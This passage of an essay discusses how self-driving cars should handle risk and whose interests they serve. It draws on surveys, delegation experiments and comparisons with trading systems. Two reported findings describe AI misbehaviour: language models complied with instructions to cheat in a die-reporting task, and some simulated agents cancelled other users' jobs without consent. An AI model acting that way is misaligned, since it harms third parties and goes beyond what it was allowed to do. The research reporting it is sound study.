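A risk-neutral car changes lanes. With no danger to the occupant, it does so at every value of w below 1, so the ethical knob makes no difference. Thoma thinks many human drivers, even with time to reflect, would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. Thoma considers this neither irrational nor immoral.

That judgement is open to question. A driver who weighted each outcome simply by its probability would prefer to stay only if she thought two deaths were more than three times as bad as one. Thoma's driver does not think that, because she values each life equally. She prefers to stay because she gives extra weight to the worst possible outcome, and to avoid it she accepts three times the chance of killing somebody.

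Thoma's other example makes risk aversion more attractive. A rescue centre can send its only team to one accident, where it will certainly save one person, or to another, where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but many people would choose the first. If the chance of saving three were only 34%, the second option would still save slightly more people on average (1.02), but Thoma finds it very hard to see anything wrong with choosing the first. The cautious choice in this example guarantees that somebody lives, which staying in the lane does not.

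### One hundred thousand lane changes

Suppose a regulator has to choose one rule for 100,000 cases like the lane change, and that what happens in one case does not affect the others. The expected number of deaths is 300 if the cars always stay in their lane and 200 if they always change lanes.

Thoma puts the chance of fewer than 250 deaths at less than 0.1% if the cars stay, and the chance of more than 250 deaths at about 0.7% if they change lanes. A recalculation with the binomial distribution gives about the same second figure (0.68%) but about 0.14% for the first, a difference too small to affect the argument. If the two totals are independent, the chance that always staying would cause fewer deaths than always changing lanes is about one in ten thousand.

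This near-certainty depends on the number of cases:

| Number of cases | Expected deaths if cars stay | Expected deaths if cars change lanes | Chance that staying causes fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 20 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 200 | 0.01% |

A regulator who still chose "stay" in all 100,000 cases would accept about 100 extra deaths to avoid a tiny chance of doing worse. Thoma considers this unreasonable and concludes that cars acting for high-level agents should be risk-neutral in each choice. A company whose small fleet meets only 1,000 such cases has less reason to be confident that the alternative would save lives overall.

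The rescue example works the same way. Over 100 pairs of accidents, always choosing the uncertain rescue saves 150 people on average instead of 100. Thoma puts the chance that it would save fewer than 100 at less than 0.5%, and the exact figure is about 0.04%. But with the 34% version, the uncertain rescue would save fewer people about 46% of the time over 100 accidents, and it would take roughly 27,000 accidents to bring that below 1%. When the average advantage is smaller, the fleet has to be larger for the uncertain rescue to be almost certain to save more people.

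The economist Paul Samuelson studied the same pattern in gambling, where people turn down a favourable bet but would accept a long series of such bets. Expected utility theory cannot easily explain a single person who does this. Thoma points out that no one in the car example is inconsistent, because the driver faces one choice and the regulator faces all of them. A driver who makes some small risky choice every day is more like the regulator, and Thoma allows that such a driver may also have reason to be risk-neutral about it. The conflict is therefore limited to choices that are rare and serious for any one user but common across a fleet.

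Independence is a strong assumption for cars that share software. Suppose the developers have underestimated the danger of changing lanes, and the true chance of a fatal crash is 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Every car then makes the same error, so it does not average out over many cases, and always changing lanes kills about 400 people instead of 200. Staying in the lane is the better rule if the true chance is above 0.15%, so a regulator who does not trust the estimates has a reason for caution unrelated to the driver's.

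### Why the game does not settle the matter

In the game, each selfish setting makes the other users less safe, so a common rule gives every user something in return for what she gives up. The lane-change case has no such exchange, because another car's decision to stay or change lanes doesn't affect the chances this car faces. If a regulator imposes risk neutrality, the only change for a cautious driver is that her car makes a choice she would have rejected. Thoma concludes that this driver would not endorse the rule, even though it saves lives overall.

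But drivers are also potential victims. Someone who is equally likely to be the person at the roadside or either of the two people in the other car has a 0.1% risk of death if the car stays in its lane (1/3 × 0.3%) and about 0.07% if it changes lanes (2/3 × 0.1%). That person can die only once, so the chance of two people dying together has no special weight for them. The cautious driver therefore has a reason to accept the common rule, provided she thinks of herself as anyone on the road rather than as the person at the wheel.

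This is how an impartial mediator reasons, but defenders of the alter ego view need not reason this way. They think the car should carry out the driver's own judgement about how to treat other people. The lane-change case shows that this judgement involves more than how much weight she gives herself, and that a car could count everyone equally and still not act as she would.

### What each answer costs

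On Thoma's argument from liberal neutrality, each user should decide how cautious the car is, because reasonable people differ about risk. The argument is easier to apply to this choice than to Gogoll and Müller's game, where everyone stands to gain from a common rule. But as with the ethical knob, the user's setting affects other people. In Thoma's example, the driver is in no danger herself, and her attitude to risk determines what happens to three others.

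Users may also feel responsible for what their cars do. They decide to take the trip, may be in danger themselves, often see the harm happen and have to live with the memory. Companies may also ask them to supervise the car. Thoma thinks feeling responsible for a choice is a considerable burden when users had no control over it and no sense that designers tried to respect their considered judgement.

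The main consideration on the high-level side is the extra deaths that cautious cars would lead to. Designers settle thousands of cases at once, and to build cautious cars for individual users they would have to ignore what they know about the total number of deaths. Thoma compares their position with that of an owner who knows that her car may do things she considers reckless.

Luck is a further reason to look beyond the individual user. Two people may use identical cars in the same way, yet only one may ever encounter a stumbling pedestrian. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin conclude that all users should share responsibility for the harm. Thoma notes that holding the manufacturer responsible would also avoid blaming people for bad luck, and that it would then be natural to frame the decision from the manufacturer's perspective.

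The high-level answer also has drawbacks. Some cars will make choices that people would disagree with even after careful thought. Governments or technology companies will also gain control over decisions that millions of drivers used to make separately. The law never regulated human drivers this closely, partly because nobody can follow detailed guidelines in the last second before a crash.

In an article for the London School of Economics, Thoma leaves the choice between the answers open, calling it hard and saying the right answer may vary with context. Designers cannot avoid the choice by declaring that the car acts for everyone, since they have to frame the decision one way or the other before they can program it. Those who write risk-neutral software, the usual kind, have already assumed the high-level answer, whether or not they have thought about it.

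A reader of that article objected that the low-level framing may give no answer. If a reasonable person could send the rescue team to either accident, asking what such a person would do does not tell an engineer which choice to program. The objection is right about fixed software, but it is weaker if users can set their own attitude to risk, because the setting then supplies the answer.

### Who answers for the result

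Many writers hold that designers and users share responsibility for what a machine does. Thoma thinks the conflict over risk makes this view harder to defend. If cautious cars cause 100 extra deaths, it seems unfair to blame designers who built them to respect users' judgement. It seems equally unfair to blame a user when a risk-neutral car changes lanes and kills two people, if the user would have stayed in the lane.

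One approach is to assign responsibility according to who was in control. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate this with two 2016 crashes discussed by the philosopher Sven Nyholm. In the first, a Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed. It could make sense to hold the person inside accountable if they had instructions to supervise the car and were ready to take over. In the second, a Google car hit a bus after wrongly predicting that the bus would yield. Google was at least partly responsible because its engineers monitored and updated the car, and the person inside had no such role.

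A person who is nominally in control of a car can have little actual control over what it does. Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe a 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system, and the car sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. US investigators concluded that the probable cause was that the test driver was distracted by a phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture, but prosecutors charged only the driver. A user who chooses a risk setting without understanding what it does could similarly be held legally responsible for a decision she never really made.

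### How far to follow the user

Clatterbuck and colleagues build on Thoma's work to discuss AI agents in general, meaning systems that act for people with little supervision. They distinguish proxies, which copy their users' attitudes to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose developers set those attitudes. The choice between them depends partly on why people care about risk. Some people are cautious only as a strategy for getting what they want. Others value acting cautiously for its own sake, and feel that something is wrong when an assistant gambles with their savings, even if the gamble pays off.

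This distinction helps with the lane change. If the driver is cautious because she wants people to stay alive, a risk-neutral fleet gives her more of what she wants, but if she values caution in itself, she loses something. That would be a serious complaint if only her own savings were at stake. It is much weaker when other people's lives are at stake, because her attachment to a way of choosing would have to justify about 100 extra deaths among strangers.

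Clatterbuck and colleagues add that automation may change which attitudes to risk make sense. Many people would refuse a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails, but would accept 100 such tosses. The average gain is $125 a toss (they give $250, apparently by mistake), and the chance of an overall loss falls from 50% on one toss to about 7% over 100. People might accept more risk in each choice if software makes many more choices for them than they used to make themselves.

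A car that acts as a faithful proxy for its user still needs limits. Some drivers would exceed the speed limit by 30 mph and cut across lanes, and Clatterbuck and colleagues think it would be unacceptable for a car to copy them. Even a cautious user's car might drive recklessly if she is very averse to being late, because it might calculate that this gives her the best chance of arriving on time. One design they discuss, "deference with guardrails", follows the user's attitude to risk unless that attitude is unreasonable. The user doesn't decide what counts as unreasonable, so the high-level agent still sets the outer limits.

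Designers who want to act for users often won't know the users' attitudes to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that anyone choosing for another person should then assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. For instance, a driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but she doesn't need permission to fix the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that excessive caution can also wrong people, by depriving them of a good chance at something they value. Buchak's principle also fits Thoma's lane-change example poorly, because it concerns risks to the person one is choosing for, and the user in that example faces none.

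*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* argues for a hybrid of personal and mandatory settings, with defaults fixed by mandate. This could work better for attitudes to risk than for self-preference. Many users would have a reason to abandon a default on self-preference, because giving themselves more priority makes the car safer for them. Choosing to stay in the lane doesn't make the user any safer, so probably few would change that default. If a tenth of the cars in Thoma's example stayed in their lane, the expected deaths would rise from 200 to 210. A regulator could therefore forbid high values of w, still let users choose how to treat risks to other people, and estimate in advance how many more deaths to expect from that choice.

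In *No ethics settings for autonomous vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings, because either would program a car to choose one human life over another. But a car with no ethics setting still has to stay in its lane or change lanes, and its designers can calculate which choice will kill more people.

### Is it a moral question at all?

Gogoll and Müller's game and Thoma's two framings both concern how a car should treat people, which philosophers usually regard as an ethical question. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez argue in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* that it is mostly political. On their account, a person faces a moral question when she asks what she should do about other people's interests, treated as ends in themselves. A political question is about what "we" should do, given a community's ends and available means.

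A driver whose brakes fail may consider what is morally right or only her own safety, but she has no time to make policy. A legislator who decides how cars should respond to brake failure is making policy, even when working alone, because the reasons for the decision have to refer to the community's goals. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues apply this distinction between moral and political decisions to a case from Himmelreich, in which someone late for a meeting could pay to override some of the car's safety features. They treat whether she should pay as a moral question and whether the law should allow anyone to pay as a political one.

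Like Evans and colleagues, they deny that today's cars can reason morally. They add that a car is part of a connected transport system, and that its passengers are not its friends or relatives. This counts against treating the car's partiality like a person's.

Some writers reply that law alone cannot guide a car. In an example from Lin, a small branch blocks the lane, and a car that obeys the rule against crossing a double yellow line stops suddenly and risks being hit from behind. A sensible human would cross the line if the road was clear. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues answer that this case needs no appeal to ethics, since the legal defence of necessity already permits people to break a rule to avoid a greater harm. They add that ethics would be a poor guide because moral theories conflict. Surveys do not help, because what most people think a car should do does not establish what it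 should do.

Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues' approach has a similar weakness. They judge political decisions by how well they serve the community's ultimate ends, and let each community rank those ends. A community that cared more about fast traffic than about pedestrians could adopt dangerous rules and still meet this standard. They accept that people can also assess any political decision morally, but deny that the moral assessment always takes precedence. A pedestrian who objects to her community's ranking will probably think the moral assessment should take precedence in her case.

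The political reading supports having high-level agents decide, but leaves open what they should decide. A legislature might conclude that letting users set their own attitude to risk serves the community well. The reading also distinguishes manufacturers from regulators, which Thoma groups together as high-level agents. Both can see the expected deaths across a fleet, but a manufacturer answers mainly to its owners and customers. When it fixes one setting for all its cars, it decides for a great many people who never authorized it to do so.

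## What people choose when the car acts for them

A legislature or manufacturer that picks one setting for millions of users can at least find out what those users would have chosen. In the best-known attempt, Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys in 2015 with a total of 1,928 participants in the United States.

| Survey | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
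| 2 | 451 | Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Imagining a family member on board, participants put their likelihood of buying a car that minimises deaths at 19 out of 100, against 50 for one that protects its passengers |
| 4 | 267 | Dividing 100 points among several algorithms, participants gave one that kills its passenger to save ten people 50 for morality, 50 as a choice for other people's cars and 33 as a choice for their own |
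| 5 | 376 | Average support for a law requiring the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | The likelihood of buying a car was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with one |

The ratings in surveys 3, 4 and 6 are medians. Participants approved of the sacrifice even when they pictured themselves in the car.

Approval of a car that sacrifices one passenger for ten pedestrians is weak evidence that people want impartiality, although Bonnefon and colleagues call that car "utilitarian". A car makes this sacrifice at any w below about 0.91, so a participant could approve of it and still think a passenger should count for several strangers. The low approval in the one-against-one case fits a modest priority for the passenger at least as well as it fits strict equality.

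### Would a mandate cost lives?

Bonnefon and colleagues infer from the last survey that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths could lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars.

A little algebra shows how much depends on the size of the effect. Let S be the number of deaths each automated car prevents by driving more safely than a person, and E the number it prevents in addition by being impartial. The law saves lives overall only if

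(adoption with the law) × (S + E) > (adoption without it) × S

Suppose a self-driving car that favors its user prevents an amount of harm S compared with a human driver, and one that weighs everyone equally prevents an extra amount E. If a law requiring the impartial car cuts adoption by 10%, it reduces total harm only if E is more than 11% of S. If the ratings of 59 without the law and 21 with it were market shares, E would have to be more than 1.8 times S, which is implausible. Dilemma cases are rare, so E is probably small. In Geisslinger's simulations, planners that counted everyone's risk caused only 2% to 4% less total harm than the selfish one, though he did not compare any of them with human drivers.

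However, the ratings don't measure sales. People gave them in an online survey about a product nobody could buy, after reading scenarios in which they died. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that they surveyed public opinion when the issue was very new, and that opinion might change. Even if an impartial rule delayed adoption, the delay would be temporary and the rule's benefit would last.

Later surveys have found the same split between what people admire and what they want for themselves. A review, *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), describes a 2023 study by Joo and Kim in which participants rated utilitarian algorithms as more ethical than selfish ones and better for society. In *Willingness to take responsibility*, Ju and Kim (2024) asked 500 South Korean university students which setting they would prefer in their own car. Of these, 349 wanted it always to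 put the driver's safety first, and 151 wanted it to sacrifice the driver if that would save many pedestrians. So people still prefer cars that protect them, at least among those in their early twenties. But 400 of the same students said they intended to buy an automated vehicle, and neither study measured how a mandate would affect that.

Sales haven't settled the question either. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes the car surveys as research into an imagined technology and notes that fully autonomous cars were still not for sale, although Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco by 2024. Taxis weaken the adoption argument because a passenger commits to much less than a buyer does and may never think about the ethics setting. The operator does have to think about it, and could still lose customers after a widely reported crash.

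### Small risks instead of certain death

In Bonnefon and colleagues' scenarios, the passenger dies for certain. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, replaced certainty with the small risks of ordinary traffic. They showed a self-driving car between two other road users to 1,807 people in Germany, a sample representative by age, gender and region. Each participant moved the car left or right in 99 steps. The chance of a collision was lowest in the middle and rose steeply towards either side, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

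The middle was the safest position for the car, so a passenger who cared only about herself would stay there. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people and towards the one with fewer, which slightly raised the total chance of a crash. Those who imagined themselves inside the car positioned it much as others positioned an empty car. In the fitted trends, imagined passengers moved the car about six steps and observers about nine as the numbers went from one person on each side to five against one, a difference that chance could explain. In a follow-up, 99 of 108 participants correctly said that the middle was safest for the car, so misunderstanding does not explain the result.

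Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain death, and that this may soften the social dilemma. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they asked participants the moral question of where the car should drive and did not ask anyone to buy it. Bonnefon and colleagues' participants also gave generous answers to moral questions when they imagined being on board. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the experiment with participants who lose money whenever their own vehicle crashes.

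de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, had participants program a car themselves. Five pedestrians step out in a tunnel, and the car can hit them or drive into the wall and endanger its driver. In four experiments with 681 people in total, the researchers varied each side's chance of serious injury. Most participants chose the wall.

In the first experiment, the driver and the pedestrians faced the same risk, which ranged from 10% to 90%. A car with any fixed w would make the same choice throughout, because the pedestrians' total expected harm is always five times the driver's. But participants became less willing to choose the wall as both risks rose, so they behaved more like Evans and colleagues' risk-averse altruist than like a car at any setting of the ethical knob.

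In another experiment, participants said how high the pedestrians' risk would have to be before the car should turn into the wall. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but always stayed below it. Participants could still have favored the driver over each pedestrian. If the driver faced a 50% risk, an impartial car would turn once each of the five pedestrians faced more than 10%. A threshold below 50% shows only that participants valued the driver less than five strangers combined (w below about 0.83).

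The last experiment tested the prediction from Gogoll and Müller's game that users would all end up with selfish settings if they could choose. Participants learned either that most people in earlier studies had usually chosen the wall or that few had. They tended to follow the majority, but many chose the wall even when they believed that most others had not. De Melo and colleagues take this as evidence against the prediction and recommend giving owners some control, within legal limits, to encourage adoption. But because nobody was in danger and a computer script controlled the other cars, the experiment is better evidence that people copy a norm they believe exists than that they would follow it at the risk of their own lives.

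### Inside the car and outside it

Changing who respondents imagine in the car has had mixed effects. In Bonnefon and colleagues' third survey, respondents rated the sacrifice as less moral when they imagined a relative in the car, though the average rating stayed above the midpoint. *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* varied whether respondents were in the vehicle and whether a human or an algorithm made the choice. The great majority favoured swerving to save ten pedestrians, whoever decided. When one life was at stake on each side, most preferred to keep straight, and more did so when an algorithm decided. The study suggests that passengers feel less guilty when the program protects them without their direct involvement.

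In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, a laboratory study with 34 participants, people preferred to sacrifice a car's passengers rather than pedestrians. In the University of Surrey's experiment, participants who had access to every perspective were more willing to buy cars that protect others. Surveys that address people only as buyers therefore probably overstate how far the public would let a car favor its user, while surveys that address them only as judges probably understate it.

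### Does the user want a copy?

The easiest way to build an alter ego might be to copy how the user drives. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu and colleagues tested whether people would like such a car. Participants drove in a simulator and later rode in simulated cars with different styles, one of them copied from their own driving. They tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did. They also preferred the style they believed was theirs, but were often mistaken about which one it was.

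This result is awkward for any system that learns a user's values from behaviour, such as Etzioni and Etzioni's ethics bot. A car that copied its user's driving exactly would be more aggressive than she wanted. She would prefer a car that drove the way she thinks she does, and it would probably be safer for everyone else. The result doesn't show whom she would protect in a conflict, since a passenger may like a wide gap or gentle braking purely for her own comfort.

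Newer work suggests that people want the car to agree with them. Ju and Kim cite research in which drivers took back control more often when a car's style went against their preferences. In the study with 34 participants, people found the machine's decision in a dilemma more acceptable when it matched their own. But many people do not want a machine to make such decisions at all. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) ran two experiments, with 254 and 269 participants, in which people judged dilemmas as onlookers and preferred to leave the decision to a human driver. Of Ju and Kim's 500 students, 453 said they would rather give control to the driver than to the car in an emergency.

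Their answers changed when being in control made them responsible for a death. Ju and Kim described a car approaching a fork at 100 km/h, with a cliff on one side and a group of pedestrians on the other. The car announces which way it will go, and the driver can let it continue or take over and choose either road. 88.2% said they would take over when the car was heading for the cliff, compared with 59.4% when it was heading for the pedestrians.

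Some of those who took over would have gone the same way as the car. Separating them out from the reported percentages gives a clearer picture of the outcomes people chose:

| The car's announced choice | Participants whose decision would kill the pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Drive off the cliff | About 48% |
| Hit the pedestrians | About 62% |

The same 500 students chose between the same two outcomes both times, but about one in seven, on balance, changed sides depending on what the car would do if they didn't intervene. Some who would not steer into pedestrians were evidently willing to let the car do it. The students answered the two questions in a fixed order, without time pressure or danger, so the exact difference is uncertain. But it suggests that users may keep a manufacturer's preset partly because leaving it alone feels less like deciding to harm someone, and not just because they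 are reluctant to open a menu.

### Choosing before the trip

People would normally choose an ethics setting in advance. In 2019, Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch studied the effect of choosing in advance in five computerised experiments with 1,225 volunteers. The conflict was mild. Carne explains in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that participants decided whether to run the car's air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off for the environment. Some decided as they went along, while others programmed the car beforehand.

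This social dilemma has the same form as Gogoll and Müller's game. People who programmed the car cooperated more than people who made the choice directly, even when they could reprogram it during the game. They did, however, adjust their programs to how the others behaved. The same effect appeared in the fifth experiment, which used an abstract game without cars. The researchers say this happens because an immediate selfish reward is less prominent when people plan ahead, so they think more about wider goals (Army Research Laboratory, *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, 2019). Gratch said the team had expected the opposite, because earlier work suggested that people act more selfishly through human representatives.

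*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also found more cooperation when participants programmed an automated vehicle in advance. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four studies in which people made fairer decisions in bargaining tasks when an agent represented them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* used a game in which a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. Groups succeeded more often when participants delegated their moves to artificial agents, although participants wrongly expected such agents to contribute less. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed humans and agents, and human drivers will share the road with self-driving cars for some time.

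These findings give some support to letting users choose their car's settings. However, forgoing air conditioning is a small sacrifice, while giving up priority in a crash could kill the user. If planning ahead makes people less attentive to immediate temptations, it may improve the settings they choose for following distance and merging, but it would not remove the deliberate, long-term wish to survive that Bonnefon and colleagues found in buyers.

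### When the machine removes the penalty for selfishness

Help from a machine at the moment of choice can have the opposite effect. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people drive small robotic cars over the internet. Pairs of players drove towards each other along a single-lane track for ten rounds, earning up to $1.50 a round for reaching the other end quickly. Players who left the track to give way slowed down and earned less.

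Suppose, with invented numbers, that two drivers on a collision course each get 10 points for an unobstructed run and lose 3 for swerving. If one swerves, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 10. If both swerve, they get 7 each, and if neither does, they crash and get nothing. Drivers who take turns giving way average 8.5. If automatic steering makes both cars swerve at the last moment, with the same loss of 3 points, two drivers who go straight get 7 each instead of crashing. Going straight is then never worse than swerving, so neither driver has a selfish reason to give way.

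Without assistance, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds. With automatic steering, this happened in only 4.7% of rounds, and nobody took turns, compared with 48.6% with automatic braking, which stops the car but leaves the drivers to sort out who goes first. Letting drivers send "Go ahead" and "Thank you" messages raised turn-taking from 5.3% to 24.7% of rounds in unassisted cars but made no difference with automatic steering, because people hardly used them. Drivers remained less courteous after the researchers switched the automatic steering off.

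The steering system treated both drivers equally, since it turned both cars aside. Such a system can evidently make its users less considerate if it protects them from the consequences of refusing to give way. In a fully automated car, the user's manners would matter less, and designers would have to build turn-taking into the software.

### The dial and the dishonest user

The most troubling evidence about delegation comes from research unrelated to traffic. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on cheating. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls and earned a cent for each point reported, so reporting a six paid the most whatever the roll. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program do it, and the researchers varied how those participants instructed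 the program.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| They chose a set of examples for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows one, report six" has to know she is cheating, while turning a dial towards profit lets her leave the details to the machine.

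The seven-position dial looked much like an ethical knob, and choosing example data resembles training a car on selected drivers. Nobody has shown that the result carries over to cars, and a few cents of false winnings are very different from a pedestrian's life. Still, the result gives regulators reason to care how a car presents its settings. A slider labelled "passenger protection" would let users choose something they might refuse if the screen showed how much risk it moved onto cyclists.

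Köbis and colleagues also compared how human and machine agents responded to written instructions. When asked to cheat fully, people complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, all since superseded, complied about 95% of the time in the die task and about 60% in a task about evading a tax that went to the Red Cross. A chauffeur might refuse a passenger's instruction to drive dangerously, but software follows it unless its designers have ruled it out. When participants chose an agent by its past reports instead of instructing one, they preferred dishonest agents. Car buyers could choose a brand whose cars put their users first in the same way.

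Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about as prosocial towards someone who had chosen to delegate a decision to a language model as towards someone for whom the model had taken over at random. In Köbis and colleagues' later studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

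Differences between de Melo's and Köbis's experiments may explain their seemingly contradictory results. De Melo's participants planned ahead, knew what their program would do and could see that other players were affected. Köbis's participants could profit without spelling out the dishonest step, and in the die task they had no visible victim. If these differences explain the results, people are most likely to choose a considerate setting when they set it before the trip and the car clearly shows who bears the risk. This is plausible but still a guess, because none of the experiments varied all of these conditions together.

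### One agent each, or one for everyone

Even considerate instructions may not produce good results when many agents act at once. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 simulated scenarios in which several people shared a resource, and compared giving each user their own AI agent with having a single coordinator receive everyone's requests. The scenarios covered a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar and group bookings, but none involved vehicles.

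The table gives results for two of the five models tested. Where there were separate agents, they could send each other messages.

| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
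| Clinic, urgent patients booked on time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did. Selfishness was only part of the problem with separate agents. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the bookings, agents often placed the order before reading the message containing the request. GPT and Qwen agents did interfere with other users, cancelling or cutting back their jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

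Paliskara and colleagues varied the number of agents and who received which requests, but not w, so their result does not show that the impartial mediator is better than the alter ego. A thousand impartial cars are still a thousand separate agents, each with its own view of the road, and they could fail to coordinate just as these agents did. The closest equivalent of the coordinator in traffic would be a central system that directed every vehicle at a junction.

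The remedies are more relevant to cars. In the computing budget task, teams of four and eight users outperformed the coordinator after the addition of a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, although every user kept their own agent. In the clinic, the researchers gave every agent the same instructions, which included booking urgent patients that day and acting on information from other callers. Opus 5's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator.

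## How trading algorithms, brokers and exchanges compare

Financial markets use both of the arrangements that *Worse Together* compared. Many separate programs trade for their owners, and a central system handles everyone's orders under common rules. Traders, brokers and exchanges use software for different jobs, and only the exchange's software has to be neutral. A car that favours its passenger is therefore not a special case.

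### Three jobs with different duties

A trader's algorithm is designed to make money for its owner. It may buy as cheaply as it can and hide its plans, and it doesn't have to consider whether the seller is making a mistake. Market rules restrict its methods, mainly by banning deception, but they don't require it to give any weight to the other side's profits.

A broker's routing software must serve the customer when it decides where to send their order. In the United States, Rule 5310 of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires brokers to use reasonable diligence to find the best market, so that the customer gets as good a price as conditions allow. The European Union's MiFID II directive requires firms to take "all sufficient steps" towards the best result for the client, considering cost, speed and the likelihood of completing the trade as well as price. This duty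 of "best execution" goes further than the three-premise argument for the alter ego view, which permits but does not require a car to favour its user.

An exchange's matching engine pairs buyers with sellers and must treat their orders alike. Many stock exchanges use price-time priority, which fills the highest bid first and, when bids are equal, the earliest. Suppose three traders have bid for the same stock when somebody sells 600 shares at the best available price.

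| Trader | Bid | Shares wanted | Time of bid | Shares bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10.02 | 500 | 10:00:00 | 500 |
| A | 10.02 | 300 | 10:00:01 | 100 |
| C | 10.01 | 200 | 09:59:00 | 0 |

B gets everything it asked for, A gets the remaining 100 shares, and C gets none because it bid a lower price, even though it bid first. The result would be the same if A were a pension fund and B a speculator, or the other way round.

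The US Securities Exchange Act bars exchanges from adopting rules designed to permit unfair discrimination between customers, issuers, brokers or dealers. Other trading systems that handle at least 5% of the volume in a share must set written standards for access and may not unreasonably turn people away. European law requires exchanges to have transparent, non-discriminatory rules on access.

As with impartial cars, treating everyone alike still leaves a choice of rule. Some futures markets divide a trade in proportion to the size of the orders at the best price, which would give B 375 shares and A 225. Neither rule favours anyone by name, but price-time priority rewards speed, so it can favour people who can afford fast connections. Wellman (2016), in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, describes a New York trader who splits an order between several exchanges. High-speed traders see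 the first part arrive in Weehawken, New Jersey, and race the rest of the order to two other exchanges in the state, with about 200 microseconds to spare. Wellman suggests matching orders once a second instead of continuously, which would make such a tiny lead worthless.

Thoma mentions both self-driving cars and trading agents when asking whether a machine acts for a low-level or a high-level agent. Finance can have both kinds of machine, because a broker's software acts for one customer and an exchange's software acts for the market as a whole. On most roads, self-driving cars have no such division of roles.

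### When the supplier has interests of its own

The company that supplies a self-driving car's software may have interests of its own, though the debate usually sets the user against everyone else. A broker's app, for instance, could encourage customers to trade more often than is good for them because the broker earns money from each trade. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US market regulator, proposed a rule meant to stop firms from using predictive analytics and AI to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investors (Vedder Price, *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*, 2025).

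The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, announcing in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) that it did not intend to issue a final rule and that any future action would need a new proposal. On the same day, it withdrew its own best-execution proposal, which ACA Global's *SEC Withdraws 14 Rule Proposals from Its Agenda* (2025) also lists. FINRA's existing rule did not depend on either proposal, so brokers still had a duty to seek good prices, but they did not become subject to a rule written specifically for software that influences customers.

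Some brokers now let customers connect an AI agent from another company to their accounts. According to the law firm Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026), eight members of the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC in June 2026 what protections cover such trading. The lawmakers cited disclosures in which the platforms warn that they may not control, supervise or audit the agents. They also worried that if many people used similar models, the agents might trade the same way at once and make prices more volatile.

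A manufacturer that offered an ethical knob might try to disclaim responsibility in a similar way. A robotaxi operator also has a conflict of interest, because faster trips let each car carry more paying passengers. It might set its cars to pass cyclists more closely than either the cyclist or the passenger would like.

### Wellman and Rajan's arbitrage agent

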